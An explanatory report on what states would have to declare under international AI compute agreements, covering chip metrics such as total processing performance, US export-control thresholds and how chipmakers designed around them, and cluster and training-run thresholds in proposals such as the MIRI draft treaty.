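# Defining what must be declared in international AI compute agreements

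## What a declaration does and the units it is written in

An international AI compute agreement would be an arrangement between states to limit, or at least monitor, the computing power ("compute") that companies and governments use to build advanced AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back while its rivals continue may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Each party will therefore want to check on the others. Proposals for such checks commonly begin with a declaration, a formal statement in which a state tells the other parties, or an international body, which AI chips, computing sites and training runs it has. The declaration scope is the set of rules that determine what a declaration must include.

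Suppose an analyst in one member state finds, in commercial satellite images, a new windowless building in another member state, with its own substation and enough cooling equipment for tens of thousands of AI chips. The building is missing from the list its owner submitted last year. Whether the owner has to explain it depends on what the agreement required states to declare. If they must declare every site above a certain computing capacity, the owner has to show that the building falls below the threshold or admit an omission. If they must declare only large training runs, the building alone doesn't prove an omission, because its operators may be running finished models for customers, and the owner can decline to discuss it without breaching the agreement. If they must declare only chips above a certain performance, the owner can answer that the building holds older ones.

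According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, satellites and intelligence work can show a state roughly what others are building, such as their investments in compute and power. But these methods do not reliably reveal what the computers are doing.

### What a declaration is for

A declaration gives inspectors a baseline to check other evidence against. If a state declares 40,000 chips at a site, inspectors can count them and compare the site's electricity use with what 40,000 chips should draw. They can also compare declarations with production, because so few companies make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, puts one manufacturer's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent. If the makers' records showed 500,000 chips delivered to a country and its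 declaration accounted for 450,000, the missing 50,000 would be an anomaly, meaning an observation that does not fit what the state declared.

A declaration is also a promise that a state can break. Leaving out a site that the scope covers is a breach even if everything inside the site was lawful, and an omission is much easier to prove than a forbidden computation. Baker and colleagues note that the agreement could also make refusing to cooperate a violation in its own right, and that other states could treat a refusal as a sign of a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

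A declaration also protects the state that makes it, because other states have no right to information outside its scope. States care about this because even routine facts can be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the location or capacity of a country's compute could reveal strategic information. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they examine.

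Nuclear inspectors check declarations for correctness and completeness, and both terms also apply to compute. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it includes everything the scope covers. If a state reports 40,000 chips at a site that holds 60,000, its declaration is incorrect. A declaration that describes that site accurately but omits another site within scope is correct but incomplete.

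Baker and colleagues divide verification in much the same way. For declared uses of compute, inspectors would confirm that developers produced their models and outputs in the way they claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules demand. For undeclared uses, which can occur even in known data centres, inspectors would confirm that the declarations account for everything happening in those centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

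Completeness is harder to check. Inspectors can check the items a declaration lists, but it doesn't show them where to look for items it omits. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. Completeness also depends entirely on the declaration's scope, because a state only has to include what falls within it.

### Chips, clusters, runs and their units

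*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" to mean a high-end data-centre chip aimed at AI work, which excludes chips for phones and ordinary office computers. It defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. In practice, the chips in a cluster usually share one large data centre, because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

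Developers use clusters for training, post-training and inference. In training, a model learns from a very large body of data. In post-training, developers improve the trained model, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot replies to a user, and an operator can run many copies of a model at once. The same chips can do all of this in the same week, so an outsider can't tell from a count of chips which of these activities is going on.

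The units for measuring this work have confusingly similar names. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 1.3. A count of FLOP gives the total computation in a training run, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works.

Since chips differ in speed, drafters need a common unit, and a frequent choice is the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 989 TFLOP/s or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s therefore comes to

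10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100-equivalents.

The declared figure would be the same whether the cluster held 101,000 actual H100s or a smaller number of faster chips. The definition has to specify the bit length, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A state that mixed the two formats could double or halve its declared capacity.

The total computation in a run is the cluster's speed multiplied by the time it runs. Chips do not sustain their rated speed throughout a large run. If this cluster averaged 40 per cent of its rated speed for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, it would perform about 10^26 FLOP. A cluster a tenth of the size would reach the same total in 300 days. A limit on cluster size therefore restricts how quickly a state could complete a large run, but capping the total requires a limit on the run itself.

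Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, which they count among its main advantages as a target for governance. The claim holds better for capacity than for use. An inspector can count chips and look up their rated speed, but it is harder to determine how many operations the chips performed over a given period, and for what purpose. Baker and colleagues still list the sensors for such accounting, and the methods for estimating how much power a given workload should draw, as open research problems.

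### The choices that make up the scope

Drafters have to settle at least these points:

- **Which chips count.** A performance floor keeps ordinary computers off the list, and anything just below the floor stays off it too.
- **What size of cluster.** The cluster threshold is the combined capacity above which a state must declare a group of chips.
- **What size of run.** The run threshold is the total FLOP above which a state must declare a training run. Drafters also have to decide whether post-training adds to that total, and whether inference belongs in the declaration at all.
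- **What to add together.** Without an aggregation rule, which sums things that would each fall below a threshold separately, a state could spread 100,000 chips over enough buildings to declare none of them.
- **What is exempt.** Universities and non-AI supercomputers are fairly easy cases. Military and intelligence sites are not, and Harack and colleagues assume that a future treaty may have to cover even those.
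- **Who may change the numbers, and how.** Sastry and colleagues recommend revisiting the list of controlled technologies periodically, since both chips and training methods improve.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. The rules must therefore also settle whether a run should be declared by the state where the chips are located or the state where the developer is based. If they leave this open, each state can plausibly claim that the other should have declared the run.

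Besides a declaration threshold, an agreement can set a higher prohibition threshold, at which an activity is banned. Drafters can also sort declarable items into tiers, with light reporting for small clusters and inspections for large ones.

### Too narrow and too wide

If the scope is too narrow, a state can do what the agreement exists to prevent and still submit a fully accurate declaration. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of rated speed perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A scope set at that level would deliberately exclude much smaller efforts. Sastry and colleagues warn of specialised models with dangerous capabilities that need little compute, and they think governments will probably need tools other than compute rules to deal with them. The problem grows as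 algorithms improve, because the same capability then takes fewer operations.

Developers could also escape a narrow scope by dividing their chips among many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must then cover small data centres as well as large ones. Their disagreement with Baker and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because the latter count all the chips an actor uses, wherever they are, and explicitly include scattered collections in what inspectors must rule out. On either account, a threshold that applies to each building separately would fail if distributed training works well.

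An overly wide scope makes an agreement harder to negotiate, because governments balk at exposing laboratories, companies and military sites that have nothing to do with the risk in question. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and concentration of power among the dangers of compute rules, and their first safeguard is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing. A wide scope also makes the agreement harder to verify. An inspectorate that can visit 100 sites a year learns much less from a list of 15,000 sites than from a list of 150. The longer list will also contain more honest mistakes, such as a moved server or a miscounted chip. Each looks at first like an anomaly, and a state that was cheating could hide its violations among them.

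The right balance between the two errors depends on the agreement's purpose. One rule Baker and colleagues have in mind would require developers to test a powerful model before deploying it widely. A threshold in the thousands of chips is defensible for that purpose, since mass deployment takes a lot of hardware anyway. An agreement meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system at all has less room for misses. That helps explain why the MIRI draft agreement, a model treaty text that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, sets its cluster threshold at just 16 H100-equivalents. Even a well-placed threshold doesn't guarantee that the agreement addresses the real danger. Baker and colleagues concede that even if inspectors proved that a run stayed under some number of operations, someone would still have to show that the number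 was related to the risk.

### The legal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international instrument in force appears to require states to declare AI chips, computing sites or training runs to one another. A 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international reporting system that computer scientists were discussing. Under that system, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for the notification before granting access. The brief also mentions reporting requirements in the EU, the US and China, but those bind AI developers and create no duty between states.

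President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary commitment covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Talks between the US and China have produced somewhat more, but nothing about compute declarations. In May 2026 the two governments planned a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from malicious non-state actors, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the outcome an "intergovernmental dialogue" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In September the two sides agreed on a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled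 a dialogue for November (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

The leaders then met in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even the suggestions for what the dialogue should take up next are about other subjects. Gilad Abiri, in an opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

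## Deciding which chips count

Drafters would probably begin with US export law, which has controlled high-end AI chips since October 2022. An export rule determines which chips a company needs a licence to sell abroad, but like a declaration rule, it needs a test that officials can apply to future chips. Chip designers have spent four years looking for ways around the US tests, so drafters can see how well those tests have worked.

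### What a test could measure

Matrix multiplication dominates AI computing, as Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures*, so a chip's peak rate of arithmetic is a reasonable first guide to its usefulness, and manufacturers usually publish it. But a limit on the speed of each chip encourages designers to split one fast chip into two slower ones. Splitting a chip does not get around a limit on speed per square millimetre of silicon, because each half has half the speed and half the area.

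Memory matters too, because a chip can't multiply numbers faster than its memory delivers them. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second, measures that delivery rate, and capacity, in gigabytes, limits the size of model a chip can hold. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor, and Shahid, in *SRE guide deploying LLMs part 3*, calls it the clearest single marker of a data-centre chip. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of a cheaper kind of memory. But a rule based on HBM would miss some serious AI hardware. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq and Cerebras build memory directly into the processor instead.

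Drafters could also set a threshold for connection speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, since developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Or they could use the manufacturing process, which engineers label in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. A manufacturer always knows which process it used, even if it doesn't know what the chip is for. However, the same processes also produce phone and laptop processors.

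Other tests don't need a measurement. A rule can cover chips that a company designed or marketed for data centres, or it can name the models. A named list is the easiest to apply, but it is always a little out of date. It would also be fairly long. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 24 chips from six companies, counting only those with both sales and price data.

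### Total processing performance

The US rules combine speed and number format in a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs, in trillions per second. Each consists of one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula doubles the figure. Manufacturers' published speeds already count both steps, so in practice an official multiplies the published speed by the bit length. With the speeds that ttsugriy lists in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, the results for the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, are

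H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992.

By this measure an H100 is worth about 3.2 A100s.

TPP is less straightforward to calculate for gaming cards. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090 as 165.2 trillion operations per second, which would make its TPP 165.2 × 16 = 2,643. But the card also performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 660.6 × 8 = 5,285. The US rules use the highest result across all formats, so the card's TPP is 5,285, slightly above the A100's. An official who looked up only the 16-bit speed would calculate half the legal TPP.

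The US measures speed per unit of area as performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon from advanced manufacturing processes. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, but its performance density would still be 19.4.

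### How designers got under the US limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a US Commerce Department rule, covered a chip only if its arithmetic speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Since a chip had to meet both, Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering only the connection speed. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but connections of only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

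The 2022 rule also set a far lower threshold, 8 trillion operations per second, for a more lightly controlled class of chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The H100 performs about 250 times as many 8-bit operations, and some phone processors of the time exceeded the threshold. A threshold this low may be tolerable in an export rule, which applies when someone ships a product, but a state could not comply if it had to declare the location of every such chip.

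In October 2023 the bureau dropped connection speed as a criterion and replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The stricter paragraph covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Both the A800 and the H800 fell under it. The milder paragraph covers less powerful data-centre chips, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

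Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, so its performance density is 2.9. Both figures are just below the milder paragraph's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Yet the H20 has better memory than the H100, with 96 GB at 4.0 terabytes per second against 80 GB at 3.35. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. An H20 can therefore generate text faster than an H100 despite having 15 per cent of its TPP.

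The US government then turned to memory. In December 2024 it put export controls on HBM itself, covering stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20 exports to China needed a licence, and it applied the same requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection bandwidth. It eased the H20 restriction that summer. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, a new rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case exports to China of two stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The rule limits this treatment to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The separate bandwidth limit is necessary because a chip's memory can improve without changing its TPP. The H200, which IFP describes as an upgraded H100, has the same processor and therefore the same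 TPP, but its memory grew from 80 to 141 GB.

Alongside these limits, the bureau added a test based on the manufacturing process. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the strictest class and was designed for data centres, unless one of several exceptions applies. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the chip excluded. A treaty could use the same presumption, because a factory can't easily tell what a customer's design is for.

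The current US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It narrows the exceptions for chip designers in countries that need a licence, and requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, about 758 H100s. The earlier chip criteria still determine which chips count towards that total. But the US government now also considers how much computing power a customer can access, because renting chips abroad could otherwise replace buying them, as the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super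 Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains.

### Counting the cluster instead of the chip

The MIRI draft agreement relies almost entirely on the combined computing power of groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit groups above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and its treaty text sets no minimum speed for an individual chip. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It* defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and notes that an annex would have to be more precise. The definition may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. The only technical requirement is that the chip be made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, which excludes little that anyone would use for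 AI today.

The draft measures a group by adding up the TPP of all its AI chips, so a designer gains nothing by making each chip a little slower. It rounds the H100's speed up to 990 trillion operations per second, which makes one H100-equivalent a TPP of 15,840 and sixteen a TPP of 253,440. Under the 2023 US rule, a company could buy 100,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each without any of them reaching the limits in either paragraph. Under the draft, 169 of those chips would exceed the threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents.

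The drawback is that much more depends on the loose definition. If gaming cards count as repurposable hardware, 48 RTX 4090s in one building exceed the 253,440 threshold, and an animation studio or a large gaming café might own that many. Excluding gaming cards would let a developer fill a warehouse with them without declaring it. The annex's drafters would have to decide whether the cards count, and they would face the same choice of tests that the US government has been revising since 2022.

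Adding up TPP also leaves out memory. A group of 107 H20s has a combined TPP of 253,376, just under the limit, but its combined memory bandwidth is eight times that of 16 H100s. It would be far more capable of running models than the limit implies. Drafters could rate each chip by both TPP and memory bandwidth and count the higher rating. An H20 would then count as 1.2 H100-equivalents instead of 0.15.

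### Gaming cards

US rules require a licence to export the fastest gaming cards to China, but the cards qualify for an exception because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends keeping this test for now. It argues that chip designers can game precise technical limits, and that nobody had proposed limits good enough to replace the test. Nvidia's H20, which was designed to stay within US limits, supports that view. But the institute also cites reports of Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards with more memory or reshape them for use in data centres. A test based on how Nvidia designs and markets its cards does not account for these later changes.

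Before GPT-5's release, IAPS estimated that a determined effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards in China over ten years. High-end cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Data-centre chips would still train large models about three times faster, and the whole stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. Gaming cards would therefore matter little to an agreement that covers only the largest projects, but a good deal to one as strict as the MIRI draft.

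Declarations allow a better test of which chips count than export rules do, because they describe chips already in place, while an exporter has to classify a card before anyone knows where it will end up. The rule could exempt a gaming card in a home computer but count the same card in a server rack. Inspectors comparing declarations with production figures would then need to know how many gaming cards had moved into racks. The usual estimates don't help with that. Epoch AI, for instance, leaves gaming chips out of its count of Nvidia's AI chips.

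### Chips for inference

Many proposed limits are about training, but exempting chips meant only for running finished models could leave part of a state's training capacity undeclared. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, requires a model to produce huge numbers of trial answers, which is inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for AI companies to disclose how they use their compute, lists these trial runs under internal inference.

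TPP may measure these chips poorly even if they are included. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li (2026), compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed. The choice of measure affects totals considerably. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity, which a treaty counting only arithmetic would have recorded, grew 2.6 times.

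### Chinese and in-house chips

A high speed floor would treat the parties unequally. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, so a floor at the H100's 15,824 would exempt it while covering most of what American companies now buy. Chinese manufacturers also compete by joining chips together. Levi Li (2026) reports in *Beyond H100* that they must now supply the connections, software and clusters to train ever larger models, as well as match the speed of high-end chips. The website version of the MIRI draft gives CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, as an example of a group it would cover. The US is unlikely to accept a rule that leaves such systems out.

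Another problem is that chips a company designs for its own use may never appear in a catalogue. OpenAI plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators of its own design by the end of 2029, in its own and its partners' data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises OpenAI on Co-Development* (2025). OpenAI presented the first public benchmarks of its Jalapeño chip on 25 August 2026, as 徐 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 芯片实测跑分揭晓,「为模型造芯片」时代来了*. But another developer could run such a chip for years without releasing any figures, and in-house chips can be used in large numbers. Anthropic uses over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake. An agreement would therefore have to require owners to declare the specifications of any chip that has no public ones, and let inspectors run a speed test on a sample.

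### Broken and stored chips

Some chips are broken, in storage or in racks that have not been switched on. If a declaration covered only working, installed chips, a state could keep 20,000 more in a warehouse and install them after the inspectors left. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem in their company disclosures by including a category for idle compute, which covers spares for replacing failed chips, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. In their example, idle compute makes up 7 per cent of the total.

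Broken chips need a stricter rule. Suppose a site declares 40,000 H100s and reports a year later that 800 of them, or 2 per cent, have failed and been scrapped. Inspectors would find that rate unremarkable, but if the chips still worked, they would amount to fifty times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored group. The refitted gaming cards in China suggest that damaged hardware can be put back into use. The safest approach is to keep every chip on the declaration, by serial number, until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

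### Converting unlike chips to one unit

By multiplying speed by bit length, TPP is meant to cancel out the extra speed that a chip gains at 8 bits. For the H100 it does, giving 15,832 (1,979 × 8) against 15,824 at 16 bits. It works less well for other chips. Google's TPU v4 performs about 275 trillion operations per second in either format:

| Chip | 16-bit speed × 16 | 8-bit speed × 8 |
|---|---|---|
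| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| RTX 4090 | 2,643 | 5,285 |
| TPU v4 | 4,400 | 2,200 |

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, on the grounds that leading developers now use 8-bit formats widely for both training and inference. A million of Google's newer TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents by this method. Epoch adds that other measures can give different ratios but that the choice seldom matters. It would matter for the TPU v4, because a state with 100,000 of them would declare about 27,800 H100-equivalents on a 16-bit basis but 13,900 on an 8-bit basis. If the state used one basis and an inspector used the other, their totals would differ by about 13,900 H100-equivalents even if no one had cheated.

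Published specifications can mislead as well. Many chips can skip some of the zeros in their calculations, and manufacturers advertise a "sparse" speed for them that is twice the ordinary "dense" speed. According to ttsugriy, AMD's MI300X has a dense speed of 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,615 trillion at 8 bits. Codesota's ranking, which is supposed to use dense figures, lists 2,615 trillion as the 16-bit speed. A company that copied that number would declare twice the capacity it had. The US formula and the MIRI draft both specify dense speeds, and any treaty should do the same. Unusual chip designs pose a deeper difficulty. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that one operation on such a chip can represent more work than one on an ordinary chip.

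In Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company with a mixed fleet logs the hours that each job uses on each type of chip, such as Nvidia's GB200, Google's TPU v7 or Amazon's Trainium2. It weights the hours by chip quality and adds them up in a single unit, for instance H100-equivalents. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) call the result "quality-adjusted GPU-hours". At Epoch's ratio, 1,000 hours on a TPU v7 would count as 2,300 H100-hours. The company publishes its conversion ratios with each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, so anyone who disagrees with a ratio can recalculate the total. An outside auditor checks the whole disclosure.

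States would need firmer ratios, because each would prefer those that made its own chips look small. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could limit the error in company disclosures to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. If the parties disagreed by a third over the ratio for chips that made up a fifth of a state's capacity, that alone would shift the state's total by nearly 7 per cent. The parties should therefore agree on a table of ratios before the first declarations and list the raw count of each chip model next to the converted total.

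## Deciding when a group of chips must be declared

Once the parties agree which chips count, they have to decide how many a company can keep in one place before its government must declare them. Proposals differ by a factor of thousands. The MIRI draft agreement sets the cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, while a 2023 US executive order set it at about 100,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals in between. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence starting at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100-equivalents. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one starting at 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

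### The covered chip cluster

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues use "covered chip cluster" to mean a group of chips that a state must declare. They define it partly by size and partly by how the chips are connected.

A group of chips is large enough to be declared if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The limits are a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 253,000 and 1,280 GB of memory. The memory limit is meant to hinder training spread over many small groups, but it also covers chips whose speed understates their usefulness, such as Nvidia's H20. Fourteen H20s exceed the memory limit, while more than a hundred would fit under the speed limit.

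The memory limit also makes the threshold stricter for newer chips. Ten H200s, for example, form a covered cluster although they are no faster than ten H100s. The parties will have to revisit the memory figure as chips gain memory if they want "16 H100-equivalents" to keep its meaning.

The connection test has three alternatives, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- The chips are physically co-located.
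- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- The owners have networked the chips to perform workloads together.

Under the first alternative, three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even without a cable joining them. Two such servers don't, because 16 H100s only equal the limit. The draft doesn't define "co-located". Epoch AI, which maps large data centres, treats buildings up to roughly 10 km apart as one site if they share a hardware owner or an operator, but the draft doesn't mention owners here. Five tenants in an office block with four H100s each would together exceed the limit, and the draft doesn't specify which of them would have to report this.

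Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. The third alternative covers groups with slower links, but whether it applies depends on how the owners use the chips. If two laboratories have ten H100s each and are linked by an ordinary connection, their chips form a covered cluster only when they work on the same job, which an inspector can't tell from the cables.

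The definition's wording needs one fix. It begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", but only the second phrase requires the chips to be connected. Read literally, any 17 H100s in the world count as a "set". The drafters evidently meant the requirement to apply to both phrases, because Article V allows smaller stockpiles to stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody combines or networks them. Their examples range from a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips to "every supercomputer", which would include a weather-forecasting machine never used for AI.

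### The register

Each state would have to send a register of its covered clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the START I arms treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons.

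Serial numbers let inspectors match the register to sales records and recognise a chip that later turns up elsewhere. But chips can be moved far in 90 days, so the draft also requires 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval for any planned transfer, whether within the country or abroad.

Crossing the threshold brings duties that go well beyond registration. By the same 120-day deadline, each state must bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors monitor how the owners use them. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move the chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. These duties would probably cause much of the resistance to a threshold of 16. An agreement that required only a list could set the same threshold with far less burden on owners.

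### The US executive order

Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, the Commerce Department had to make companies and other organisations report the location and computing power of their large clusters. A cluster qualified only if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023).

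Because a cluster had to meet all three conditions, a company with 45,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring data centres would have had nothing to report. The order also did not specify a bit length, so its threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s or half that number.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have closed the first gap. Federal Register (2024) drops the single-data-centre condition and raises the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It measures computing speed "without sparsity", which rules out the inflated figures some manufacturers publish, but it still doesn't specify the bit length. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on any cluster they planned to acquire within six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and training runs. President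 Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

Reporting plans in advance is worth copying. The MIRI register lists chips that a state already has, so a half-built data centre would not appear until the chips arrived, even if other states had watched the construction for a year.

### A test by electrical power

Drafters could also set the threshold in megawatts. The White House's July 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, so 100 MW would power roughly 100,000 of them, close to the threshold in Biden's order.

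A power threshold would suit an agreement whose parties refuse to disclose their hardware, because other states can estimate a site's power supply from its substation and transmission lines without knowing which chips are inside. But each more efficient generation of chips does more computing per megawatt, and a site that mines cryptocurrency can draw as much power as one that trains models. The White House order deals with the second problem by counting only load "dedicated to" AI, but applying that rule requires knowing what the computers are doing. A treaty would also give developers a reason to stay below its threshold. The order did not, because it was meant to speed up their permits, so it will provide little evidence of how easily a developer could evade a power threshold.

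### From run threshold to cluster threshold

Scher and colleagues derived their cluster threshold from the limits they wanted on training runs. In their draft, inspectors must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal. The time a cluster needs to reach either figure is

time = run threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip sustains. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit operations, at which an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion per second, and a utilisation of 50 per cent, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform

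16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years, or twice as long with 16-bit operations. So someone with an undeclared cluster could easily do a run that requires inspectors' approval without getting it, but a prohibited run would take years.

The cluster threshold gives less protection to the draft's limit on post-training. Because many capable models are already public, the draft also prohibits more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s would reach that in 73 days. To get two years of protection here as well, the parties would have to lower the cluster threshold to between one and two H100s, which Scher and colleagues consider far beyond what anyone could enforce. An agreement like theirs therefore has to depend on other evidence for post-training.

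### How long a violator would wait

Turned around, the formula gives the cluster threshold for any run threshold, provided the drafters know how long a violator might be willing to run the chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when a long run stops being worthwhile. A developer with a fixed deadline can start now on today's chips or wait and buy better ones. If computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T gets

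H(S) × (T − S)

operations per dollar, where H(S) is the price-performance of the chips available at the start. Waiting raises the first factor at the rate g and shortens the second. The two effects cancel out when g × (T − S) = 1, so the longest useful run lasts 1/g years.

Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because developers usually fix their training method at the start. Adding their rate of improvement gives

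L = 1 ÷ (hardware growth rate + algorithm growth rate).

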